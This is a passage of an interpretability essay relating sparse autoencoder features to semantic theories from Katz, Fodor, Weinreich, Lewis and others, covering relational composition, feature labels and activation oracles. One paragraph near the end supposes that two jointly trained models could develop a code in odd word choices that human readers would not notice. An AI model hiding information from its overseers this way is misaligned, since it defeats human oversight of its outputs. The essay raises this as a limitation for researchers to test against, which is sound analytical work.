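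A circle can meet both conditions if the angle gives the day and the distance from the centre gives the intensity. Engels and colleagues found something similar in their groups of latents, where the largest source of variation was usually intensity. They also accept Olah's distinction, and say their title means only that some features have more than one dimension. In Olah's view, interpretability researchers could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, whereas a failure of addition or scaling would reopen many basic questions.

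This is a good answer to the objection that circles refute linearity, but it doesn't help with SAEs that assign one direction to each latent. Olah himself compares a multidimensional feature to an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of which is privileged, so no finite dictionary can list them all.

### Dictionaries of planes

If a feature can fill a plane, the dictionary's entries could be planes. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups directions into blocks and allows only a few blocks to be active at once. A block of two directions has two strengths, one for each direction, and either may be negative. Together they form a vector whose length shows how strongly the block is present and whose angle gives the position within it.

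Penalising the length of a block's vector of strengths removes the incentive to add latents. Suppose a block's two directions are at right angles. A hue halfway between them needs strengths of 0.71 and 0.71, which an ordinary SAE would penalise as 1.41. The length of the vector (0.71, 0.71) is 1, the same as for every other hue on the circle, so adding a direction for that hue would not reduce the penalty.

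Fel and colleagues tested three versions on artificial sums of known shapes. The blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance in each shape, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. But the data had the structure that the method assumes, so this test couldn't show whether real networks have it. In the image network DINOv3, blocks described the activations more compactly than single directions did, and most of the concepts they found had two to four dimensions. One block covered a rabbit's face, with the eyes and nose in different regions. In InceptionV1, another image network, neurons known as curve detectors responded to different parts of one continuous shape.

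Dalili and Mahdavi's version also adjusts the number of dimensions in each block. In Mistral 7B, they selected eight blocks that respond to the names of months. Two of these accounted for 67% of the activity, and the months formed a complete ring in calendar order within one of them. On GPT-2, their method reduced absorption but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

Gärdenfors's prototypes suggest a dictionary of points instead, which would reconstruct each activation as a weighted average of stored examples. Bhalla and colleagues show why this fails when a text contains two concepts at once. If every text mentions both a colour and a day, each stored point represents a combination, such as red on Monday, and none represents the colour alone. One remedy is to keep a separate set of points for each concept and add the averages, so that the dictionary consists of parts that add up,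 as it does with blocks. Bhalla and colleagues associate this approach with *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel et al., 2025).

These repairs keep much of the idea of a component. A block recurs across many inputs, is either active or inactive, and combines with other blocks by addition. But a temperature block contributes something different at every temperature, whereas MALE contributes the same thing to *uncle* as to *bull*. The temperature block is more like the variables in Goodenough's kinship analysis, such as genealogical distance, except that it varies continuously.

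As a result, many words no longer correspond to a set of parts. *Chilly* is a region inside the temperature block, so a list of active blocks would be the same for a chilly day and a hot one. Katz and Fodor's theory required the list to give a word's meaning. For concepts like this, the repairs therefore replace their idea of a definition but keep their idea of a stock of reusable parts.

It is also unclear how large a part should be. Fel and colleagues treat the whole subspace as the atomic unit, since any choice of axes within it is arbitrary. But reconstruction alone favours large blocks, and a four-dimensional block could contain two unrelated circles. Engels and colleagues' test could detect whether a block has two parts that vary independently. Such a block would be two components that training had combined.

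## Can a sum of features capture how parts are related?

A dictionary's entries combine by addition, whether they are single directions or whole planes, and a sum is the same in any order. The linguist Uriel Weinreich made a similar complaint about Katz and Fodor in *Explorations in Semantic Theory* (1966), arguing that their projection rules merge the markers of all the words in a sentence into one unordered set. In Yamashita's summary in *A Development of Semantic Theories in the Twentieth Century*, the meaning of a sentence becomes "an unstructured heap of features".

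### Three cats and a mouse

In Weinreich's examples, *woman detective* and *detective woman* would have the same reading, and so would *Three cats chased a mouse* and *A cat chased three mice*.

We can apply Katz's rule for modifiers in *The Nature of a Semantic Theory* to the first pair, *woman detective* and *detective woman*. Suppose that *detective* has the marker (Human) and a distinguisher about solving crimes, while *woman* has (Human), (Adult) and (Female). For *woman detective*, the rule starts with the noun's marker, (Human), and adds (Adult) and (Female). For *detective woman*, it starts with all three and has no new marker to add. Both phrases therefore have the same markers in the same order.

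This matters little, because a woman detective and a detective woman are the same person. *Houseboat* and *boathouse* would have been a better pair, since a houseboat is a boat and a boathouse is a building.

The sentences about cats pose a more serious problem. Both heaps contain the number three, cats, a mouse and chasing, but nothing ties the number to the cats. *The cat chased the mouse* and *The mouse chased the cat* would also get identical readings. Katz and Fodor's rules follow the grammatical tree, which distinguishes these sentences, but the rules use the tree only to decide what to combine, and the finished reading doesn't record it. Katz and Fodor wanted readings to explain which sentences are paraphrases, so identical readings would wrongly make these sentences paraphrases of each other.

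Weinreich's remedy was to allow two ways of joining features. In a cluster, order makes no difference. A daughter is both female and someone's offspring, so *daughter* is a cluster. In a configuration, order matters. A chair is furniture for sitting on, but the chair itself doesn't sit. Subjects form a cluster with their verbs, and verbs form a configuration with their objects:

- *Cats chase mice:* (cat, chase → mouse)
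- *Mice chase cats:* (mouse, chase → cat)

He also let one word add features to another. When we hear *pretty children*, we tend to assume the children are girls. Katz and Fodor's selection restrictions can check whether *pretty* may go with *children*, but they can't add the information that the children are female.

Katz answered his critics in a 1967 article. His entry for *chase* from that year, which Keith Allan reproduces in *A history of semantics*, has slots for the participants. Roughly, X moves fast, follows Y and intends to catch Y, which is also moving. The subject's meaning fills X and the object's meaning fills Y, so *the cat chased the mouse* and *the mouse chased the cat* get different readings. But a marker such as (Following Y) is a different kind of part from (Male), because it is incomplete until another word fills the gap. Katz's later readings, according to *On Markerese*,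 were trees of markers. He therefore kept the markers after Weinreich's objection but no longer treated a sentence's meaning as just a collection of them.

### "Kill" and "cause to die"

If a sentence's meaning needs internal structure, a single word's meaning may need it too. In 1968 the linguist James McCawley proposed that *kill* comes from CAUSE, BECOME, NOT and ALIVE, nested like this:

X CAUSE [BECOME [NOT [Y ALIVE]]]

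As an unordered set, these parts would not specify who dies. McCawley thought that the nested structure not only defines *kill* but also underlies any sentence containing it, and that the grammar gathers the four parts together and replaces them with the word. One attraction of this account is that it explains why *Ann almost killed Bill* has several readings, since *almost* can apply to different parts of the structure. Ann may have nearly fired a gun but changed her mind, or she may have shot Bill and he nearly died.

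Fodor replied in 1970 with *Three Reasons for Not Deriving "Kill" from "Cause to Die"*. If the two expressions have the same underlying structure, they should behave alike in longer sentences. He argued that they don't:

| With *cause to die* | With *kill* |
|---|---|
| John caused Mary to die, and it surprised me that she did so. | Unacceptable: John killed Mary, and it surprised me that she did so. |
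| John caused Bill to die on Sunday by stabbing him on Saturday. | Unacceptable: John killed Bill on Sunday by stabbing him on Saturday. |
| John caused Bill to die by swallowing his tongue. (Either man may have done the swallowing.) | John killed Bill by swallowing his tongue. (Only John can have done it.) |

In the first pair, *did so* must stand for an earlier verb phrase, and *killed* doesn't supply "die". In the second, *cause to die* describes two events that can have different dates, while *kill* allows only one date. In the third, Bill can be the one who swallows only if he is the subject of his own clause, as in *Bill to die*.

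McCawley's defenders could reply that CAUSE does not mean the same as the English word *cause*. In an example from Katz, a gunsmith repairs a sheriff's gun badly, it jams in a gunfight, and the sheriff is shot dead. The gunsmith caused the sheriff to die but did not kill him. If CAUSE covers only direct causing, we would expect *kill* to sound wrong with two dates, one for the act and one for the death. To explain the other two pairs, the defenders must also assume that once a word has replaced its parts, later rules of grammar cannot apply to those parts.

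That assumption has a problem, because some modifiers do seem to apply to only part of a word's meaning. *Ann opened the window again* can be true even if nobody had ever opened the window before, as long as it had once been open. In that case, *again* applies only to the window's being open. Fodor's sentences are good evidence that *kill* is not derived from a clause like *cause to die*, but they do not show that its meaning has no parts.

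Even if a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had a latent for death that was active on *kill*, adding "death" to "John" and "Mary" would leave open which of them died.

### What lives in a bowl?

Prototypes also have a problem with combination, because the typical example of a combined concept may not fall between the typical examples of its parts. Most people think of a goldfish as a typical pet fish, but it is not a typical pet, like a dog, or a typical fish, like a trout.

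In 1981 the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith used such cases against theories that treat membership in a category as a matter of degree. In fuzzy set theory, the standard version, an item's degree of membership in a combined category is the lower of its degrees in the two parts. A guppy therefore can't be a better example of a pet fish than it is of a fish, although it plainly is. Allan reports that the linguist George Lakoff rated a tomato 0.68 as a vegetable and 0.14 as a fruit. By the same rule, a tomato scores only 0.14 as both a vegetable and a fruit, though it is hard to think of a better example.

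A different formula might fix the numbers, but Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore argued that no formula could fix the underlying problem, because the prototypes of a pet and a fish don't contain the necessary information. For example, neither includes the fact that pet fish live in bowls. Fodor and Lepore concluded that prototypes cannot be the meanings of words if they do not combine to give the meanings of new phrases.

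The best reply separates understanding a phrase from knowing about the things it describes. The psychologist James Hampton found that when people combine two concepts, they pool the attributes of both and drop those that conflict, such as fur and living underwater. They also add what they know from experience, such as that pet fish are often kept in bowls. Someone who hears *pet squid* for the first time has no such experience but can still understand that it means a squid somebody keeps at home. On this view, prototypes do combine, and people associate pet fish with bowls because they have seen goldfish kept in them.

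A 2007 experiment by Andrew Connolly, Fodor, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman weakens this reply. People rated "baby ducks have webbed feet" as less likely to be true than "ducks have webbed feet", although nothing about being a baby conflicts with having webbed feet. So people don't simply carry over every typical attribute of the noun that fits the modifier.

This is easier to answer for dictionary learning, because the sum describes a stored activation, not the steps that produced it. One layer of a network can detect "pet" and "fish" together and add "lives in a bowl" to the activation as another feature. An SAE trained on a later layer can then include that feature in its sum. We should therefore expect the activation for *pet fish* to contain more than the latents for "pet" and "fish", and the extra content should be smaller for an unfamiliar phrase such as *pet squid*. Representing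 who did what to whom is harder, because the sum itself has to record the relation.

### The dog and the man

Suppose that one activation has to represent *The dog bit the man*. As a plain sum, it is

dog + bite + man

If a sentence's vector is the sum of its words' features, *The dog bit the man* and *The man bit the dog* have the same vector. Adding a "subject" direction and an "object" direction doesn't distinguish them, because both sentences have a subject and an object. For the vectors to differ, each noun's contribution has to depend on its role.

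One solution is to give each noun a separate direction for each role. With four entries, and leaving out *bite* because it is the same in both sentences, the directions might be:

| | As subject | As object |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| man | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

*The dog bit the man* is now (1, 0, 0, 1), and *The man bit the dog* is (0, 1, 1, 0). Both are still sums, but of features such as "dog as subject" and "man as object" instead of "dog" and "man".

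Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe a more general solution. They use the example of a duck sitting on a capybara, which a plain sum can't distinguish from a capybara sitting on a duck. Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that such relations are beyond neural networks in principle. One of the many replies is to multiply each vector by a matrix for its role before adding:

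r = Ax + By

In the example above, A copies a noun's two numbers into the first two entries and B copies them into the last two. But the roles can also share entries. In a space with many dimensions, A and B can be random rotations, which leave nearly all the resulting directions nearly perpendicular to each other. To check whether the dog is the object, we take the dot product of r with B times the dog direction. Interference increases with the number of roles, because each role adds more directions to the same space.

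Repeating the process can represent nested structures too. Let M₁ mark the first branch of a tree and M₂ the second. In a simplified version of McCawley's analysis, John is one branch under CAUSE, and the other branch contains Mary and "dead":

r = M₁(John) + M₂(M₁(Mary) + M₂(dead))

John's vector goes through M₁ alone, while Mary's goes through M₁ and then M₂. Swapping John's and Mary's vectors changes the result, so the result records who died.

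Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have components called attention heads that could work this way. The heads in each layer copy information from earlier tokens to later ones and multiply it by a matrix. Wattenberg and Viégas caution that the match is inexact. For instance, a single head's matrix can carry only part of a vector, and different heads' matrices are not guaranteed to keep their contributions separate.

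### Echoes

If networks do use such matrices, a dictionary should contain duplicates, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. They imagine activations of the form x + Ay, where x and y each combine a few features from the same set of m. When A is a random rotation, each feature appears in two nearly perpendicular directions, so dictionary learning finds 2m latents. Combining three such vectors, each with its own rotation, would produce 3m.

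Echoes would add to the confusion over feature splitting. Someone might take two latents for dogs to represent two kinds of dog, when one represents a dog doing something and the other a dog having something done to it. Echoes would also complicate attempts to control a network. If each token's activation contained its own features plus a rotated copy of the previous token's, a classifier trained on the last word of a prompt, often a harmless word like *the*, might detect toxic language only through the rotated copy. Subtracting the classifier's direction would then leave toxicity in the current word untouched.

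Networks could also multiply features together, giving each pair its own direction, so that m features produce up to m² directions. There are hints of this in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied. Wattenberg and Viégas note that its dictionary has one latent for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. Many pairs would be too rare for an SAE to learn. For example, Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough to find when "inspiring architecture" is not.

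The evidence for echoes is still indirect. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a 2024 report in which an SAE trained on attention-layer outputs learned many latents for tokens that the model expected next, which could be echoes of the latents for the tokens themselves. They propose looking for a single matrix that turns many latents into their supposed duplicates. In a space of 768 dimensions, some matrix will map any 768 independent directions exactly onto any 768 others, so researchers should fit the matrix to some pairs and test whether it predicts the rest.

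### Where do networks keep track of roles?

A language model has a separate activation vector for each token, and the tokens come in order, so an analyst with all the activations has more information than a single sum provides. The prediction that the dog and the man will be confused is therefore clearest when one vector represents a whole text, as in the embedding models that Peng, Kleinberg and Garg studied. It also applies when an analyst only lists the latents that are active somewhere in a sentence.

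*Do Large Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared how four language models represent sentences with the same or reversed roles. People judge sentences to be less alike when the roles are reversed. In the models, similarity depended on the sentences' grammar, not on whether the participants kept their roles. Denning and colleagues found little information about roles in any subset of the models' hidden units, but some attention heads tracked roles reliably even when the grammar changed. We would expect roughly this result if the models encoded roles mostly in links between tokens, which an SAE trained on one activation at a time does not describe.

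Work by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, which Wattenberg and Viégas discuss, also supports the idea of links. They found that language models can tie two tokens together with something like a shared identification number. If a text says that Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome, part of the activation for *Alice* resembles part of the activation for *Paris*. Only the resemblance matters, and the numbers could be different in the next text. Dictionary learning looks for directions that recur with the same meaning, so it may find nothing useful in these numbers.

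*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) shows that models retrieve such pairs in more than one way. After reading "Ann loves pie" in a list of similar statements, a model can answer "Who loves pie?" by using the pair's position in the list. Across nine models, position became unreliable in the middle of longer lists, and the models also relied on the word *pie* and on a direct pointer to *Ann*. A complete account of how models retrieve these pairs would have to cover all three mechanisms.

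### Countries, capitals and verbs

Sums may capture some relations well enough. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined latents for concepts, such as China, with latents for relations, such as "capital of". They gave Gemma 2 2B short prompts and recorded the strongest latents at each layer. They then linked latents in neighbouring layers whose activity rose and fell together, and discarded latents active in many unrelated texts. The remaining connected groups often corresponded to a single concept or relation.

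They then asked the model a question, set the latents in one group to zero and strengthened those in another. If the question was about China's currency, for instance, they could remove "China" and "currency" and strengthen "Nigeria" and "capital". The model's top answer was then *Abuja*, with a probability of 70%. This table shows how often such changes produced the intended answer:

| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
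|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, currencies and languages of countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating English words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing verbs, such as to the past tense | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For countries, 90% is very close to the 89% (0.96 × 0.93) we would expect if the two changes succeeded or failed independently. Whole groups also did better than single latents, which succeeded only 75% of the time when both parts changed. Deng and colleagues chose some of the groups by checking that removing them had the expected effect, which makes success more likely, but they tested the changes on questions with different wording.

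The results for the verbs were much worse. Replacing both parts never produced the right antonym or past tense, and worked for synonyms only 2% of the time. In one case, the researchers tried to change a request for the antonym of *break* into a request to capitalise *include*. The output was *Exclude*, which is capitalised but is also the antonym of *include*, so the model had applied the old relation to the new verb. Deng and colleagues suspect that attention heads handle relations like these better than groups of latents do.

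The success with countries also doesn't show that the model can keep track of roles. Each question has one country and one relation, so "China" and "capital" can fit together in only one way. Weinreich's heap would have been enough. A harder test would use two of each:

- What is the capital of China, and what is the currency of Nigeria?
- What is the capital of Nigeria, and what is the currency of China?

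Asking for the capital of China and the currency of Nigeria should activate the same four groups of features as asking for the capital of Nigeria and the currency of China: one group for each country and one for each relation. But the answers to the first question are Beijing and the naira, and the answers to the second are Abuja and the yuan. Researchers could look for whatever else differs between the network's activations on the two questions and transfer it from one to the other, leaving the four groups alone. If the network then gave the other question's answers, they would have found what ties each country to its relation.

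### What else belongs in the dictionary

A dictionary that covered relations would need entries for more than features. Several of the additions that linguists made to Katz and Fodor's theory have possible counterparts in networks, though the pairings are inferences:

| What a plain sum loses | Addition to the theory of meaning | Possible entry for a network |
|---|---|---|
| Which noun is the object | Weinreich's configurations; Katz's X and Y | A matrix for each role |
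| Which noun a description belongs to | Weinreich's clusters | A rule for matching tokens |
| What one word implies about another | Weinreich's transferred features | A step that detects some features and writes others |

Matrices could make the dictionary both smaller and more informative. If activations have n dimensions, listing m features again for a new role takes m × n numbers, while a matrix takes n × n. The matrix is smaller whenever there are more features than dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis assumes. It also predicts how the network will represent a feature in a role that the feature never filled in the SAE's training data, which a list of separate latents cannot do.

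To capture links between tokens, Wattenberg and Viégas suggest training a dictionary on the differences between tokens' activations instead of on the activations themselves. This may work for grammar, since researchers found a matrix for the language model BERT that turns the distance between two words' activations into the number of steps between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree. A latent for such a difference might mean "adjective of" or "object of". Training on differences probably wouldn't help with Feng and Steinhardt's identification numbers, which could differ from one text to the next. The dictionary would have to specify which part of each activation to compare and how close a match counts as a link.

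## Does naming a feature explain what it means?

Even if a dictionary had entries for every feature, every role and every link between tokens, each entry would still need a name, such as (Human) in Katz and Fodor's theory or "Arabic text" for a latent. The philosopher David Lewis argued that a theory of meaning made of such names leaves out meaning.

### Translating English into Markerese

*General Semantics* (Lewis, 1970) treats semantic markers as the vocabulary of an invented language, Markerese. Assigning markers to a sentence translates it into Markerese, but we can know the translation without knowing what would make the sentence true. "Semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics," Lewis wrote. He thought a translation into Latin might do as well, except that the designers of Markerese can make it unambiguous.

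Markers seem to explain more than Latin would because they look like English. If we replaced (Human) with (K7) and (Male) with (K8) throughout the dictionary, Katz and Fodor's rules would find the same ambiguities and anomalies. But someone who read that *uncle* contains (K7) and (K8) would not learn what an uncle is. To understand the entry, the reader must already know what the markers stand for.

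Lewis preferred to ask what a meaning does and then find something that does it. The meaning of a sentence determines whether the sentence is true in given circumstances, and the meaning of a common noun determines which things it applies to. He therefore started from functions, which he called intensions. The function for *Today is Tuesday* returns "true" for any Tuesday and "false" for any other day. The function for *pig* returns the set of pigs in each possible state of the world. Such a function connects words to things that are not words, which a string of markers does not do.

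### What Katz said in reply

In *Common Sense in Semantics*, Katz (1982) argued that theories of this kind explain something other than meaning. He held that a theory of meaning has to account for what speakers recognise about their language, such as which expressions are synonyms. *One plus one is two* and *Seven is a prime number* are both true in every possible world, so they have the same intension, but they differ in meaning. This is a good objection to equating meanings with intensions, but Lewis had already written in 1970 that intensions are only part of what meanings are.

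Even a theory that only assigns each sense a number can identify synonyms correctly. In Katz's example, *urine* and its vulgar synonym both get 74, while Quine's *creature with a heart* and *creature with a kidney* get 17 and 27. Katz counted this as a success that theories based on reference could not match. But it also illustrates Lewis's complaint, because we can identify every synonym correctly without knowing what 74 means.

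Markers, unlike numbers, also account for inferences such as the one from chasing to following. In a fable by Katz, Achilles writes *The police chased the demonstrators* "in markerese" and finds that he has already written the conclusion, that the police followed them. We can still ask why the conclusion must be true whenever the first sentence is. Katz's answer was that its truth conditions are part of the first sentence's truth conditions. That explains the inference only if markers have truth conditions, which Lewis said the theory had failed to provide.

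A later defender, the philosopher David Pitt, replies in *On Markerese* that markers need an interpretation just as formulas in logic do, and that logicians use formulas because they make structure visible. He regards Lewis's demand for truth conditions as a mere preference, since Katz came to think that a word's sense does not determine what it refers to. This defends markers by limiting them to showing how meanings are related to each other, so something else has to connect the system to the world.

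### Water on another planet

Putnam had already pointed out that a green lemon is still a lemon. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), he imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical formula. In 1750, a speaker on Earth and his double on the other planet could have had all the same beliefs about what they called *water*, but Putnam held that their words referred to different liquids. He also admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He still meant elms when he said *elm*, because some people in his community could tell them apart.

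If Putnam is right, a complete list of the components in a speaker's mind would not determine what the speaker's words refer to. Other philosophers, including Fodor for a time, replied that two speakers with the same components in their minds share a narrower kind of meaning, which explains why they behave alike.

For a neural network, this narrower kind may be enough. Suppose two networks learn from the texts of the two planets, and the texts are identical because nobody has discovered the formulas yet. The networks could then have identical weights and an identical latent. We might label it "water" in one network and "XYZ" in the other, and we couldn't tell from the inside of either network which label was right. But the difference would not affect any prediction about what the networks write next.

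### A latent is more than its label

The label "Arabic text" is also a translation, from a direction in activation space into English, and we understand it because we know English. To that extent, a feature label is like a semantic marker.

Lewis's objection applies mainly to researchers who stop at a latent's label. The marker (Human) comes with no procedure for deciding what is human, whereas a latent's encoder computes a strength for every possible activation and its decoder fixes what the latent adds to the reconstruction. The latent therefore already has something like the functions that Lewis wanted, and the label is an attempt to describe them. These functions are not quite intensions, because their input is an activation and not a state of the world. For example, a latent for Arabic text can be just as active on a false sentence in Arabic as on a true one.

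Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher, thought many of his colleagues were in danger of treating a feature's name as an explanation of its meaning. In 2024 he argued against what he called the strong feature hypothesis, which combines the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis with the claim that each feature is monosemantic, so that a person can understand it in isolation. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of labelled latents would completely describe the network.

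His main objection is to answers that only postpone the question. If we ask how a network recognises Arabic and learn that it has an Arabic feature, we know where the network stores the result but not how it computed that result. The feature might detect letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might depend on grammar. We could test this with Persian, which uses nearly the same letters. The feature should be active on Persian text too if it only detects letters, but not if it depends on Arabic grammar.

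Smith later reviewed his own argument and wrote that this regress was probably always fatal to versions of the hypothesis that assume monosemantic features. If a network understands a concept by activating a feature for it, he asked, "how does the concept feature understand the concept?" He found it easier to defend a version in which features are the network's main internal format but need not make sense to people, though he was still sceptical of it. He also thought he should have called the strong hypothesis wrong rather than possibly wrong.

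The regress shows that a label can't complete an explanation, but it is less of a problem for explanations that continue past the label. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose work Smith drew on, allowed theorists to explain a mind by simpler minds inside it, as long as each step led to something less intelligent and the last step led to something mechanical. Researchers can trace a latent back in the same way, to the earlier latents that activate it and eventually to the tokens. Wierzbicka stops a similar regress at semantic primes, which people already understand. A network has no words that it understands in advance, but an explanation of it can stop at the input tokens and output probabilities, because neither needs a further feature to interpret it.

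### Knowledge without a feature

Tracing latents back this way works only if the network's knowledge takes the form of features, and some of it may not. If a chess player finds a legal move by picturing the board, we still have to explain how the player finds a legal move on the pictured board. At some point the player must be able to do it without consulting another representation. Following Dennett, Smith called such knowledge tacit. A network could move knights correctly because many small mechanisms together have that effect, even if no direction in its activations represents the rule.

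The chess program AlphaZero is a clearer case, because it combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it prefers one move to another because the positions 200 moves deep in the search were better on average. A researcher could find where the program stores its decision, but the reason may not be stored in any single place. In that case, even a very long list of features would not include the reason.

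Even where a feature exists, we may not be able to tell from texts what it is for. Many computer programs repeat a step a fixed number of times and use a variable to count the repetitions. The counter has a simple and essential job, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. Researchers usually label latents by looking at the texts that activate them most. If a network has such a counter, this method may produce a misleading label or none at all. To understand the counter, we would have to know what the rest of the network does with it.

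Smith concluded, borrowing from Wittgenstein, that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network. He had noticed something like this when studying how small language models handle relative clauses, where several latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. The texts that activated these latents most strongly suggested something more specific, so someone who labelled them from those texts alone would have missed what they did in the sentences he studied.

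If meaning is use, however, we need to know how much use establishes a meaning. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, discuss this problem for the words that language models learn. The problem comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who imagined someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. This person's answers fit ordinary addition, but they also fit "quus", which gives the same results for numbers below 57 and gives 5 in every other case. Past use alone cannot show which rule the person was following. Barman and colleagues found that models added almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on but failed abruptly on longer numbers.

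The same doubt arises about latents. Every text a researcher has checked might fit both "Arabic text" and "Arabic text except poetry". The doubt is less serious here because Kripke wanted to know what makes a person's answer correct, and not just what the person would say. A researcher who labels a latent only needs to know what the latent will do, and the encoder already fixes that for every activation. The researcher can therefore find out which label fits by testing the latent on Arabic poetry.

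### When a label explains something

A label of a few English words can explain something if it is a claim about what a latent will do. "Arabic text" then implies that Arabic text activates the latent and that little else does. It may also imply that the latent makes Arabic words more likely to come next. The first prediction is about what causes the latent to activate and the second is about its effects, and either could be false. If both are true, the label supports predictions about texts and changes to the latent that nobody has tried, which a mere translation into Markerese does not.

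Early labels often failed to match what activated the neurons they described. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Jing Huang and colleagues, examined labels that GPT-4 had written for ordinary neurons, not SAE latents, in GPT-2 XL. The researchers chose 300 neurons whose labels had very high scores. These neurons were active on only 64% of the phrases that fitted their labels, and only half of the phrases that activated them fitted the labels. For instance, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on a sentence about Thursday and active on one about Philadelphia.

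The high scores were misleading because each came from only ten texts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if "2001" appears in one of the ten texts, which is unlikely.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons affected the model's answers in the way their labels implied. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, then replaced the values of some neurons with their values from a different prompt. If the labels identified the right neurons, the answer should have changed to suit the other prompt. For most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked no better than choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose activity followed the relevant words worked much better, so the model had useful neurons that were not found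 by using the labels.

Even telling whether a label was right could be hard. It was unclear whether "years between 2000 and 2003" included 2003, or which foods counted as "pizza and related food items". The researchers wrote that "the explanations often need their own explanations", which is close to what Lewis said about markers.

### Five labels instead of one

A single label may fail because the neuron or latent responds to several unrelated things. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this by giving each neuron or latent five labels. They collected 1,000 texts that strongly activated it, sorted them into five groups by meaning and had a language model label each group. They then generated new texts to fit each label and measured how often these produced more activity than ordinary texts did. A score of 1 means the new texts always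 produced more, and 0.5 is chance.

| | GPT-2 XL neurons | GPT-2 Small latents | Gemma latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the five labels | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Average of the five labels | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Single label from an earlier method | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Part of the large improvement for neurons comes from scoring the best of five labels, which gives five chances to succeed. When Kopf and colleagues gave the GPT-2 XL neurons other neurons' labels, the best of five still scored 0.65. The fair comparison is therefore between 0.85 and 0.65, which is still a clear gain.

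Latents show hardly any gain, and none of the methods does much better than guessing. This is surprising, since SAEs are supposed to produce units that are easier to describe than neurons. The measure may partly explain this, because a latent is exactly zero on most text and the formula that Kopf and colleagues give counts a tie between two zeros as a failure. That could also explain how an average fell below 0.5. The results do show that dividing a latent's texts into five groups is not enough to make its labels reliable.

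### What activates a latent and what it changes

Most labels describe only what activates a latent. For example, labeling Bricken and colleagues' latent for *the* in mathematical prose this way omits that it also makes nouns such as *denominator* more likely. Hoang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Arad and colleagues that distinguishes latents that mainly capture patterns in the input from latents with an understandable effect on the output. A label could describe a latent's inputs perfectly and be useless for describing its effect on the output, or the reverse.

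In July 2026, Hoang and colleagues studied how SAE latents in one layer of Gemma 2 2B affect the model's output, using three kinds of SAE with about 65,000 latents each. They removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how each removal changed the model's scores for every next token. If a latent had one fixed effect, all these changes would point in the same direction.

They compared latents involved in two kinds of task. In one, the model had to recall a fact, such as the country a city is in. In the other, it had to follow a pattern in the prompt, for example by finding an earlier run of random words and copying the word that came after it.

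| | Latents for facts | Latents for patterns in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Latents with enough data to analyse | 10,632 | 239 |
| One consistent direction of effect | 25 | 3 |

Depending on the kind of SAE, 14% to 36% of the latents for facts had effects that varied within a few dimensions, compared with only three of the 239 latents for patterns. The latents for patterns still mattered. In one task, removing nine of them together cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active latents usually left it above 90%.

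A latent for copying has no fixed effect on the output, because the model has to raise the score for *apple* to copy *apple* and the score for *car* to copy *car*. The label "helps to copy the word that came next last time" could still be accurate. Researchers could test it by predicting, for each new prompt, which word's score will fall most when they remove the latent. A researcher who instead looked for words that the latent always promotes would find none, and might conclude that it had no clear function.

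This is good evidence for Smith's view that we should start from what a feature does, though it comes from one layer of a small model. It also means that a label sometimes has to describe a rule that depends on context, which a short phrase such as "Arabic text" cannot do.

### Descriptions in full sentences

Another approach describes the whole activation instead of labeling separate latents. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained language models, which they called activation oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle receives a question in ordinary language, along with an activation that replaces some of its usual input. The researchers trained it on questions whose answers they knew, such as questions about the text that produced the activation.

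Sentences can express things that a list of labels leaves out, such as that the dog bit the man or that the temperature is slightly below freezing.

This also partly answers Lewis. He allowed that translation can help us if we already understand the language we translate into, and everyone who reads an oracle's answers understands English. We know what would make "the dog bit the man" true, but not yet what would make it a true description of the activation. The activation might represent the event itself, or only contain enough clues for the oracle to infer it. For example, if the activation contains a feature for the Eiffel Tower, an oracle may answer that the model is thinking about Paris, because the oracle has learned where the tower is. That answer would be reasonable even if the model had not represented Paris.

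A second model could check the description by rebuilding the activation from it. Success would show that the description preserved most of the information, but not that we had understood it correctly. If the two models trained together, they might develop a code in which odd word choices carried information that no human reader would notice. Two translators can also turn a text from English into Latin and back accurately without knowing what it is about.

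Smith's examples are also a problem for oracles. If the reason for a decision is spread over a long search, no single activation contains it. And training an oracle only on questions about texts doesn't teach it to describe an internal counter.

Oracles therefore need the same kind of test as labels. Researchers could ask an oracle what the model will write if they change a particular part of the activation, then make the change and check the prediction. They should put the same question to a second oracle that is given only the text. If the second oracle predicts the result equally well, the first has shown only that it can predict what usually follows such a text.

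## Does the model use the features that a dictionary finds?

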